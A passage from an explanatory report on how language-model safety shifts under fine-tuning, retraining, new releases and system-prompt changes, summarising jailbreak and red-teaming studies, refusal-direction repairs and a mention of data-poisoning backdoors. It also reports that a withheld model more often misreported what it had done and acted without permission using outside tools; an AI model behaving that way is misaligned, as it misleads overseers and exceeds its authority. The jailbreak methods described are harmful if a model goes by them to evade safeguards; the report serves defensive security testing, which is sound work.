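Suppose the shop fine-tunes its model on a few thousand old support chats, all polite and within policy. Even so, the model may afterwards answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then tested both with 330 harmful instructions. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it follow nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples with no harmful content, written to make the model put obedience first, had much the same effect on both models. Fine-tuning on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly, also weakened refusals, though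 less.

### How much a harmless fine-tune can change

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the harmless-data version of this experiment on newer models. They trained on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, either adjusting all the weights or using LoRA, which takes less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The table shows the attack success rate on direct harmful requests and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

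| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU | Qwen 2.5 7B: attack success | Qwen 2.5 7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

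The most dramatic results come from training that also damaged the models in other ways. The Llama model with all its weights trained on 5,000 examples scores little better on MMLU than the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, so no company would deploy it. The LoRA results are closer to ordinary practice, and the one for Llama with 5,000 examples is the most worrying in the table. That model lost only three points of general knowledge while its attack success rate rose sevenfold, so it would probably have passed a check of answer quality. The same training barely affected Qwen.

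A perfect safety score before retraining gave little protection. Guo and colleagues gave copies of Llama extra safety training, on either 256 examples or about 10,000, and both versions then refused every harmful request in the test. They then trained all the weights on 100 harmless examples, and the attack success rate rose to 85.7% for the 256-example version and 59.6% for the other. The 256-example version ended up worse than the ordinary model, which had started at 6.2%.

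Heimann and Jacob (2026) used a milder recipe in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with LoRA for one pass over 2,000 school mathematics problems and repeated the experiment with five seeds. The model's accuracy on such problems rose from 58.2% to 68.4%. Its refusal rate on 420 harmful prompts fell from 95.5% to an average of 81.0%, so it failed to refuse about four times as many as before.

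The model's refusal rate on 350 harmless prompts also fell, from 19.8% to 7.3%. The gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts shrank by only two points, which suggests that it mostly became more likely to answer any prompt. A shop that tested the model only with messages from honest customers could easily mistake this for an improvement, because it would see only the drop in wrongful refusals.

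### Predicting the damage from the training data

Heimann and Jacob's results suggest that the shop would find it difficult to tell from the training data whether a fine-tune was risky. Llama 3.2 3B still refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after training on the mathematics problems, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca with the same recipe. Training on mathematics is not reliably safe, though. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, trained the larger Llama 3.1 8B on the same collection of problems with LoRA, and attacks then succeeded on 34% to 39% of prompts in three safety benchmarks. After training on medical questions, the range was 33% to 38%. The two teams used different models, settings and test prompts, so their results can't explain why one Llama model stayed safe after the mathematics training and the other did not.

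Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful training data. Attack success on the ordinary Llama model was then 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A second selection method gave 66.7%. Careful selection reduced the damage here, but the model still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

Screening the training data for harmful content is not enough, so someone also has to test the trained model. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that poisoned examples that have little effect on their own can create a backdoor when diluted with clean ones. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), training on some sets of false facts misaligned the model, although two automatic screens flagged at most 2.25% of the examples in any set.

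### Why mathematics lessons affect refusals

A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. Researchers have found that a few directions, meaning particular combinations of these numbers, carry much of the signal to refuse. Removing the signal along those directions tends to make the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it tends to make the model refuse harmless ones.

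Training on mathematics changes the model in whatever way reduces its errors on mathematics. Nothing in that objective rewards it for leaving the refusal directions alone. Asif and Amiri call the resulting overlap interference and measure it as

interference = length of the part of the change along the refusal directions / length of the whole change

An interference score of 0 would mean that learning the task left the refusal signal unchanged. A random change would score about 0.03, because the researchers describe refusal with four directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. In one training run of Llama 3.1 8B, interference rose from 0.12 to 0.46 while attack success rose from 7% to 41%. The paper does not name the training data for this run, and its main experiments use ten harmful examples, so these numbers may not apply to fine-tuning on harmless data.

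Guo and colleagues propose a somewhat different explanation, in which the model still recognises a harmful request but fine-tuning disturbs the last steps that turn this recognition into a refusal. As evidence, they copied the internal state after the final layer from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model computes its next-token scores almost directly from that state, so copying it would restore most of the original answer wherever the damage had occurred.

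Other evidence supports the idea that models still recognize harmful requests after fine-tuning. *DataShield* (2026) found that harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable inside models after harmless fine-tuning, even though the models became more likely to comply. Guo and colleagues also made fine-tuned models begin their replies with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". For the version of Llama with about 10,000 extra safety examples, this cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights. For the version with 256 extra examples, the rate fell only from 85.7% to 34.9%.

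Where the damage occurs is less clear. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 2 7B Chat with a version that others had fine-tuned on medical data. At one middle layer, the refusal signal was about a quarter weaker in the medical model, and almost none of the loss came from changes to that layer's weights. Changes to earlier layers must therefore have caused most of it, which fits poorly with an explanation based on the final steps. Both teams could be right about the models they studied, since those models were different.

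### Repairs, and how to test them

If fine-tuning weakens the refusal signal without erasing it, a small amount of safety training could restore it. Guo and colleagues found that training on ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after a fine-tune on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 safety examples were enough after a fine-tune on 5,000. General abilities mostly survived the repair, although one model lost more than ten points on a reading test.

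Asif and Amiri try to prevent the damage instead. Their method trains small added modules and penalises changes along the refusal directions:

total loss = task loss + λ × (length of the change along the refusal directions)²

A larger λ protects refusals more strongly but limits the model's learning more. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on mathematics this way, attacks succeeded on 3.5% to 5% of prompts, compared with 34% to 39% after ordinary LoRA training. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 79.3% instead of 81.0%.

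Heimann and Jacob change how much each part of the training text counts. Final answers make up only 5% of the tokens in their mathematics data, so the written reasoning dominates ordinary training. Giving the answers and the reasoning equal weight raised the refusal rate from 81.0% to 85.7%, recovering about a third of what fine-tuning had removed, with almost no loss of accuracy. They expect no such benefit where the answer makes up most of the text, as in a typical support chat.

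Chhabra and colleagues repair a finished model without further training by adding the original model's refusal direction to its weights. They tried this on five publicly available specialist models, and the table shows results from three of the types of test they used. GCG is an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that will make the model comply. The specialist requests are harmful requests from the model's own field.

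| Fine-tuned model | Plain requests: before → after repair | GCG attack: before → after repair | Specialist requests: before → after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

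All the "before" figures come from models that had already been fine-tuned, so they do not measure how much of the weakness fine-tuning caused. They do show that a narrow test can mislead, because a company that sent the three Llama models only plain harmful requests would have found nothing wrong with any of them. The 0% that Guo and colleagues achieved with ten safety examples also covers only direct requests, so the repaired models might still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

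A repair could also make a model refuse harmless instructions. Chhabra and colleagues tested 1,000 such instructions and found that their repair changed the share refused by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points.

The shop can use Chhabra and colleagues' repair only if it has access to the weights. If it fine-tunes through a provider's service, it can add safety examples to its training data and test the result, but it can't measure refusal directions or edit the model.

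### Training the same model twice

A provider may also train a replacement from scratch. Pretraining, the long first stage, teaches a model to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model with the same weaknesses.

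The experiment used 25 data recipes, which differ in their text sources and in how developers filtered and mixed the text. For each recipe, it included three 1-billion-parameter models pretrained from different seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the text. Each of these 75 models was then post-trained in two separate runs that differed only in the order of the examples, giving 150 models. Each of the 150 answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times at temperature 1, and a classifier judged whether each of the roughly 9.6 million answers was a refusal.

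Every model thus has a list of 3,212 success rates, one per prompt. The correlation between two lists is 1 if the rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. Rates based on 20 answers are noisy, so even two identical models would score below 1. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues calculate

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of model A × reliability of model B)

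where a model's reliability measures how consistent its rates are between two halves of its answers, adjusted to the full 20. For example, a measured correlation of 0.93 between two models with reliabilities of 0.95 becomes 0.93/0.95, or about 0.98.

The table compares pairs of models by what they have in common. A template is a reusable jailbreak text into which an attacker inserts a harmful request.

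| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts that break one model at least 9 times in 10 and do the same to the other | Template leads of 10–20 points that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run (only the post-training seed differs) | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe, but not the pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Pretraining again causes most of the fall in correlation. Using different data as well lowers the correlation only from 0.811 to 0.779. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes.

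Part of the 0.811 correlation arises because nearly all models tend to refuse the plainest harmful requests and give in to the strongest jailbreaks. For 1,212 of the prompts, the researchers could estimate and remove the effects of each template's average strength and each request's average difficulty. The gap in correlation between pairs of models from the same pretraining run and pairs from different runs then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

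Reusing the seed does not reproduce the model either. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, with the same code and data. Models built on these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, hardly above the 0.814 for different seeds with that recipe. The correlation was only 0.851 even between models built on the two new runs, which used the same hardware and software. Small differences in how GPUs carry out the calculations, like those that make replies vary at temperature zero, are apparently enough to make a long training run produce a different model.

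### When old attacks are enough

Security teams often concentrate on the attack that worked best last time. Among 91 attack templates, the most effective one was the same for both models in 67% of pairs of models that differed only in the post-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data. Some of these changes occurred because two templates of almost equal strength can swap places by chance. But even when one template led another by more than 20 percentage points, the order reversed in 8.9% of cases between different pretraining runs, compared with 0.05% between post-training seeds.

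Old attacks are still quite useful. The 10% of prompts that most often broke one model succeeded about 93% as often against models from another pretraining run on the same data. If the shop's provider trains a replacement, rerunning the recorded attacks will therefore probably reveal many of its weaknesses.

Rerunning the old model's list of jailbreaks will miss attacks that failed against that model but work against the new one. Of the prompts that broke one model at least nine times in ten, 39% did not break a model from another pretraining run that often. The same holds in reverse, so roughly 39% of the new model's most reliable jailbreaks would not have been on the old model's list. Some of this difference comes from the strict cut-off, since even models from the same pretraining run differ on 25%. A full retraining therefore requires a new search for weaknesses, and Chang and colleagues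 likewise suggest that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming.

After changing the post-training seed, the shop could reasonably rerun its old attacks without searching for new ones. It should still run them, because a model's average failure rate and its list of weaknesses vary for different reasons. Across the 150 models, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in average failure rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. A new seed can therefore leave the same jailbreaks at the top of the list while making all of them work somewhat more often.

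This leniency should not extend to fine-tuning on new data. The fine-tuning experiments changed what the model learned, while changing the post-training seed only reordered the examples. Small changes earlier in training can also affect refusals. Chang and colleagues cite a study that compared branches of one pretraining run. The branches differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text, but they refused differently after identical post-training.

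The correlations are more trustworthy than the absolute success rates. By the classifier's labels, the models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time on average, but a check against human labels lowered this to 27.8%. Two of the researchers also labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. With their labels, and without the correction for noise, the correlation was 0.156 higher for pairs of models from the same pretraining run than for pairs from different runs, compared with 0.203 higher with the classifier's labels. The 95% interval for the human-label figure is 0.036 to 0.294, so models from the same run do seem to be more correlated, but how much more is quite uncertain.

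### From small models to commercial ones

The largest models in Chang and colleagues' study have 1 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The gap in correlation between same-run and different-run pairs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. These results show no steady trend, so they are a poor basis for extrapolating to larger models. Larger models might learn the intended rules more thoroughly and so share more of their weaknesses, or they might not. Repeating the experiment with larger models would take a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues mention a set of 7-billion-parameter models that each took about 15,000 GPU hours to pretrain, and a proper comparison needs several such runs.

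The fine-tuning evidence has a similar gap. Apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the experiments with harmless data used open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to the largest models.

The experiments also leave out most of what a commercial provider does between training a model and releasing it. Researchers typically fine-tuned a model and tested it without adding safeguards. A provider can mix safety examples into the training data, reject a version that fails its tests, and add filters to the one it releases. If ten safety examples can undo much of the damage, a provider that adds them routinely may never release a model as bad as the worst ones in these studies. The results show how much training can change a model, but not how often those changes reach customers. They apply more directly to an organization that downloads a model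 and fine-tunes it, because its only safeguards are the ones it adds itself.

These studies mostly measured whether models refuse requests for harmful information. They did not test whether an assistant keeps to a refund limit or ignores instructions hidden in a support ticket. Fine-tuning on old support chats might well make the shop's assistant better at applying the returns policy but more likely to help with a phishing email, so the shop should test both.

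## Security measured across successive releases

At some point the shop's provider will announce a new version of the model and a date for withdrawing the old one. Last year's security result may not hold for the new version, even if that version scores better on every published benchmark. The new version has new weights, and in controlled experiments even a change of seed or data altered which attacks worked. It may still be at least as secure as the old one, because developers learn of new jailbreaks after each release, can train the next model to resist them, and test it before they sell it.

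In an early comparison in 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave seven types of task to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, and found both improvements and declines. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work and a later study by Liu and colleagues, in which updates of GPT, Llama and Qwen did not consistently make the models harder to attack. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, but the comparisons below all involve versions with different names.

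### Three Claude models and 7,826 harmful requests

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a report from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The test used 7,826 harmful intents (short descriptions of things a model should refuse to help with) in ten categories. For each intent, every model faced an adaptive search, which reacts to the model's answers, and a single-message persuasion attack, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model. Another language model wrote the attacks. A scoring model flagged possible successes for a panel of five judge models from different developers, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four of them called the answer harmful.

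| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Adaptive search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, failed three times as often as Fable 5. Part of the difference comes from how often each model replied, since an empty reply can't be harmful. Fable 5 returned text in only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, adaptive search worked nearly as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. Empty replies do not explain the persuasion results, where Fable 5.1 did far worse than Fable 5 whether we count all attempts or only answered ones. Empty replies protect the owner,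 but a model that gives many of them may also leave honest customers without an answer.

Franco acknowledges a flaw in the comparison between the two Fable models, which is that they faced different attacking models. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, when the original attacker, Qwen3-32B, was no longer the strongest available, and so replaced it with the newer Qwen3.8-27B. The model that guided the adaptive search also changed. A better attacker would raise the success rate even if the two Fable models were equally secure, so the threefold rise reflects changes in both the target and the attacker.

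Franco argues that the new attacker cannot explain the whole gap, because a stronger attacker should help in every kind of test, yet the gap is much wider for persuasion than for adaptive search. Under adaptive search, the success rate for child-safety requests fell from 10.17% to 5.49%, which is good evidence of a real improvement in that category. The argument from the uneven gap is weaker, because an attack that gets only one message may depend more on the attacker's skill than a search that can correct its mistakes. Testing Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle how much of the gap the attacker explains, but Franco has not done so.

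The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner because both faced the same attacker. But they belong to different product lines, and Opus 4.8's successor is Opus 5. So the only comparison here between a model and its direct replacement is the one in which the attacker changed.

Newer versions have appeared since. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares its new model with Claude Fable 5.2, which Franco did not test.

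### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used the same attack method against four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. An automatic search made about 10,000 attempts against each model and kept the best attack it found for each combination of attack style and topic. The success rate is the share of these selected attacks that drew a harmful answer, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter model. This rate can't be compared with Franco's rates, which cover all attempts. Mitra ran the search three times per model with different seeds, and also sent each model 400 harmful requests without the search.

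| Attack success rate | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a search, all topics | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| After a search, cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| After a search, misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Without a search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Moving from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 would probably have reduced a company's security, even though Gemma 3 is the newer model. All three searches against Gemma 3 succeeded more often (32.9% to 35.2%) than any search against Gemma 2 (9.7% to 30.6%). If the two models were equally secure, chance alone would separate two groups of three results this completely one time in ten, so Mitra does not claim statistical significance. (The first version of the paper did, because of a programming error since corrected.) The success rates without a search also suggest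 that Gemma 3 is less secure.

Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suspects that this change disturbed its safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images and had the lowest rate, so any such damage was avoidable. The models also grew with each generation, and Google may have changed its training data or methods, so the experiment can't identify the cause.

### Image prompts and generated code

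Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, had 26 professional red teamers write 726 harmful prompts, half as text and half as text with an image. They sent the prompts to four commercial models and later to their successors, and people rated how harmful the answers were. The table shows the attack success rate for each model and its successor.

| Models | With an image | Text only | All prompts |
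|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 19% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 9% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% | 62% → 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% | 39% → 34% |

A shop that tested only text prompts would see the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 as a slight improvement. If its customers can also upload photos, the threefold rise for prompts with images matters more. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often than their predecessors, which may explain part of the rise.

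Seventeen people rated the older models' answers and twelve rated the newer ones'. A stricter second group could have produced some of the increases, though it would not explain why two families improved. Having the same people rate both sets would have been better. The paper's main text and appendix also give conflicting first-phase rates, such as 4.3% and 30% respectively for GPT-4o on text. The table uses the appendix rates, which match the overall changes Ford and colleagues report.

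A model can also create security problems without being attacked, by writing insecure code. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases per family. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks in five programming languages. One automatic test checked whether a program worked, and another ran it on an input designed to expose a particular weakness. The prompts did not ask for secure code.

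In all seven families, the newest main model produced working, secure code more often than the first. But the share of programs that worked but failed the security test changed less consistently. For OpenAI's main models, it was 30% with GPT-4o, about 10% with GPT-5 and 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For Google's, it was about 31% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and still 28% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the share of all programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%. Working but insecure programs are the dangerous ones in practice, because a developer who checks only whether the code works will accept them.

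Average scores also hid regressions on particular weakness types. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weakness types where models failed most often. OpenAI's newest models sometimes wrote C code that read memory outside the permitted range, a fault the security tests never found in working code from GPT-4o. Some weakness types have only one or two tasks, so these results may not hold for other programs. The tasks are also older than most of the models, and developers may have trained on them, which would exaggerate the improvements but not the regressions.

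### Why some studies find steady improvement

Other researchers have found that newer models resist jailbreaks better. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four Llama and eight GPT models with 11 published attack methods, each applied to 60 harmful questions. Attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a family. *SoK* (2026) reports a similar trend among models released between 2023 and 2025. Attack success rates averaged about 17% for the two most robust models, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

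The disagreement most likely comes from the choice of attacks. Huang and colleagues prepared theirs with Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o-mini and appear to have reused them on all 12 models. Mitra's results show that reusing attacks can be misleading. When Mitra replayed attacks from the other generations on Gemma 3, only 4.5% to 6.7% succeeded. A tester who reran the attacks selected against Gemma 2 would therefore have seen the success rate fall from 19.0% to within that range, and might have concluded that Gemma 3 was safer. But a new search against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time.

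This bias always favours the newer model. The tester keeps the old attacks because they worked on the old model, so those attacks tend to do worse on any other model, even an equally weak one. Old attacks remained much more effective in Chang and colleagues' retraining experiment than in Mitra's, but Chang's attacks came from a common set, whereas Mitra's search had adapted each attack to a particular model. Successive Gemma generations also differ from each other more than two training runs on the same data do.

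Developers may also have trained their newer models on published attacks. Franco's findings and those of Huang and colleagues are compatible if newer models resist old, fixed attacks well but new, adaptive ones less reliably. Six fixed methods that Franco tried succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, with nearly 47,000 attempts per model. Ford and colleagues also used fixed prompts but found two model families getting worse, so fixed attacks do not always favour the newer model. However, their prompts were original and probably less familiar to developers than 11 published methods.

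Studies can also disagree because they allow different numbers of attempts. Santos de Moura and colleagues found no significant change in security between the first and second Qwen releases with one program per task. When they allowed 50, the share of tasks with a working solution but no secure one rose by 7 percentage points. The second release was about as secure on a typical attempt, but there were more tasks that it apparently never solved securely.

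Changing how attacks are judged can reverse a ranking of models. If a single vote from Franco's panel of five judges had been enough to count an attack as successful, Opus 4.8 would have been the weakest model, with an attack success rate of 10.39% compared with 9.91% for Fable 5.1. If all five judges had needed to agree, Fable 5.1's rate would have been three times that of Opus 4.8, at 4.11% and 1.37%. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule. Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer fully satisfies the harmful request, so their judge can count an attack as failed when it produces a partial answer that human raters might still call harmful.

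The mix of topics also affects the average. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 over all ten categories, but a test confined to cybersecurity would have shown a large improvement. Opus 4.8 failed in 9.24% of Franco's cybersecurity attempts and Fable 5.1 in 1.17%.

Headline figures from different years can't show whether models have improved. In the MLCommons benchmark, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 points in the previous edition. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and judges had all changed.

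### A new version that failed its tests

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better at completing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed from its predecessor in two ways. It was more often dishonest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes the same two problems.

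Either fault would matter in the shop's assistant, which might issue a refund without the required human approval or tell a customer it had passed on a complaint when it hadn't. If OpenAI had assumed that a more capable successor was at least as safe, it would have released the model.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new models, which says the company adjusted the conditions under which the models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Testing therefore led to a repair before release.

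The provider's testing is a good reason to expect that the worst regressions will never reach customers. It is a weaker reason for the shop to apply its own earlier result to a new release, because the provider decides which regressions are acceptable without knowing the shop's refund limit, tools or system prompt.

### What can be inferred from a predecessor's result

The jailbreak studies by Franco, Mitra, and Ford and colleagues cover eight cases in which one model replaced another in the same family. The jailbreak success rate rose in four, fell in three and stayed about the same in one. Eight cases can't show how often replacements in general are less secure, especially since the researchers chose which models to compare, striking regressions may be more likely to get published, and the Fable result partly reflects a stronger attacker. The eight cases are still enough to reject the presumption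 that a newer version is at least as secure as the one it replaces.

A predecessor's result still indicates a model's rough level of risk. In Ford and colleagues' study, the four families kept the same order in both generations, with Claude the safest, followed by GPT, Qwen and Pixtral. A buyer with no other information would have chosen well by picking the family with the best earlier result, but the exact rates would have misled them, since Claude's rate doubled between generations.

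The old result is less useful for predicting particular weaknesses. Franco's requests to develop software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. The attack success rate for misinformation rose from 16.7% on Gemma 2 to 79.6% on Gemma 3. If the shop retested only the topics on which the old model had failed, it could easily miss the new model's worst problem.

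How much the shop can rely on an old pass also depends on the margin. In the four cases that got worse, the success rate rose by a factor of 1.4 to 3. An old assistant that gave unauthorised refunds in 0.5% of dishonest requests would pass if the ceiling were 1%. A 1.4-fold increase would bring its rate to 0.7%, which is still acceptable, but a threefold increase would bring it to 1.5%. If the old rate were 0.1%, even a threefold increase would bring it only to 0.3%. These factors come from tests of harmful requests to models without a shop's tools or policies, so refund failures could change by more or less. Even so, they give the shop a reason to test the successor sooner when the predecessor only just passed.

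## How security changes when the weights stay the same

Even if the shop declines the new version and keeps its old model, with the exact weights that the testers examined, the test result can go out of date. An employee may edit the system prompt, and the customers and attackers who write to the assistant will change no matter what the shop does.

### The same attacks under a different system prompt

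Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, measured how much the system prompt alone can affect a model's resistance to jailbreaks. They used each of three published jailbreak methods to turn each of 50 harmful requests into an attack on seven open models in their default setting. They then sent the same attacks, unchanged, to the same models under five other system prompts, each describing a personality, such as a conscientious person who takes pride in their work. None of the prompts was meant to affect safety. The researchers set the temperature to zero and used GPT-4 as the judge.

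The table shows the attack success rate for some of the 21 combinations of model and attack. PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN are the jailbreak methods.

| Model | Attack | Default setting | Lowest and highest with the five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | LAA | 2% | 10% to 58% |
| Llama 2 13B | LAA | 14% | 6% to 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LAA | 90% | 38% to 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AutoDAN | 54% | 2% to 58% |
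| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 16% | 12% to 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | LAA | 92% | 90% to 96% |

In 18 of the 21 combinations, at least one prompt raised the success rate above the default. That count overstates how consistent the effect is, because the highest of five results will often beat a single default result by chance. The largest increase was only one or two requests out of 50 in nine of the 18 combinations, and at least ten percentage points in seven. In 12 combinations, at least one prompt lowered the rate.

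These effects would have been hard to predict by reading the prompts. The conscientious personality raised LAA's success rate against Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%, but it didn't change AutoDAN's success rate against the same model or LAA's against Llama 2 13B. Even rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can matter. LAA succeeded against Llama 2 13B in 6% of attempts with the original description of an agreeable person, and in an average of 18.4% with ten rewordings of it.

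Companies rarely give their assistants a personality test profile, so Park and colleagues also tried 15 job descriptions from a public collection of prompts. When they attacked Llama 2 7B with LAA, the success rate ranged from 10% for an executive assistant to 86% for a creative writing coach. All 20 prompts they tried on this model gave a higher rate than the default setting's 2%, so the default result was a poor guide to almost any real use of the model.

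Attack prompts may act on the same refusal signal that fine-tuning can weaken. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama 2 13B's internal state just before it began to answer, and the classifier separated successful attacks from failed ones almost perfectly. Prompts that moved this state further in the direction associated with success also succeeded more often. The researchers found a correlation and do not claim that the shift made the attacks succeed.

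The most dramatic result did not carry over to two further collections of harmful requests, where the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B stayed at 0% under every prompt. The researchers judged those answers by searching for refusal phrases, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, since the same method showed a rise from 2% to 56% on the original requests. LAA's success rates under different prompts moved closer together as the temperature rose, while AutoDAN's moved further apart. All seven models have 7 to 13 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024, and current commercial models may well vary less.

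I would still expect a shop to learn little from a test of its model without the system prompt that customers will face.

It should also rerun its recorded attacks after every edit to that prompt or to any hidden instructions the provider adds, even if the edit only tidies the wording. Plain harmful requests are not enough for this check, because they never succeeded without a jailbreak under any of the personality prompts. An attacker doesn't need to know the system prompt, since attacks the researchers prepared against the default setting worked about as well as those they prepared against the altered one.

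### Changing inputs and changing right answers

Data drift is a change in the inputs a system receives. Concept drift is a change in the right answer for a given input, or, in the definition that *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites, in the relation between the input and the target. If x is an input and y its right answer, the probability of meeting both together is

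p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

Data drift changes p(x), and concept drift changes p(y | x). Many authors use the terms more loosely. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), for example, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution p(x, y).

If the shop's customers start asking about opened boxes more often, that is data drift. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, that is concept drift, because the assistant should now refuse a return on day 20 that it used to accept. Someone who reads only the incoming messages can notice the first change but not the second, since customers may write the same things as before. To detect concept drift, the shop has to compare the assistant's recent decisions with the answers that are now correct.

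### How fast malware and fraud detectors decay

Researchers have studied both kinds of drift longest in malware detectors, which learn from labelled examples to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. A malicious program stays malicious, but the detector classifies it only by features such as the permissions it requests. A permission that mostly malware requested in 2014 may be common in harmless apps a few years later.

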